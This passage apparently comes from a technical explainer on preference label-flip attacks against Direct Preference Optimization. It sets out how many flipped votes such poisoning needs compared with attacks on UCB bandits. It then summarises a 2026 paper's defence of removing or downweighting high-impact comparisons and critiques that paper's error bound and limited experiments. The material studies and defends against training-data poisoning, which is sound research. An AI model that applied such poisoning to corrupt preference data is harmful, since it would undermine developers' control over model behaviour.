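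The gradient adds up all the comparisons, so for a given target it usually grows in proportion to the dataset's size, and the number of flips has to grow at the same rate. This is far more manipulation than an attack on UCB requires, because the dataset contains all the honest comparisons from the start.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the $K$ comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect. This effect, $\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the same whichever way the vote went, so developers can calculate it from data that may contain false votes. A milder version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Both versions require an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips, just as many bandit defences require a budget.

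Removing honest comparisons also shifts the result. The paper's explicit upper bound on the total error is never lower than the largest error that $K$ flips could cause without any defence, so the bound alone does not show that the method helps. In experiments on three public datasets, removal worked best when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. Most of the analysis covers the simplified model with fixed features, and the tests beyond that model used only small neural networks.
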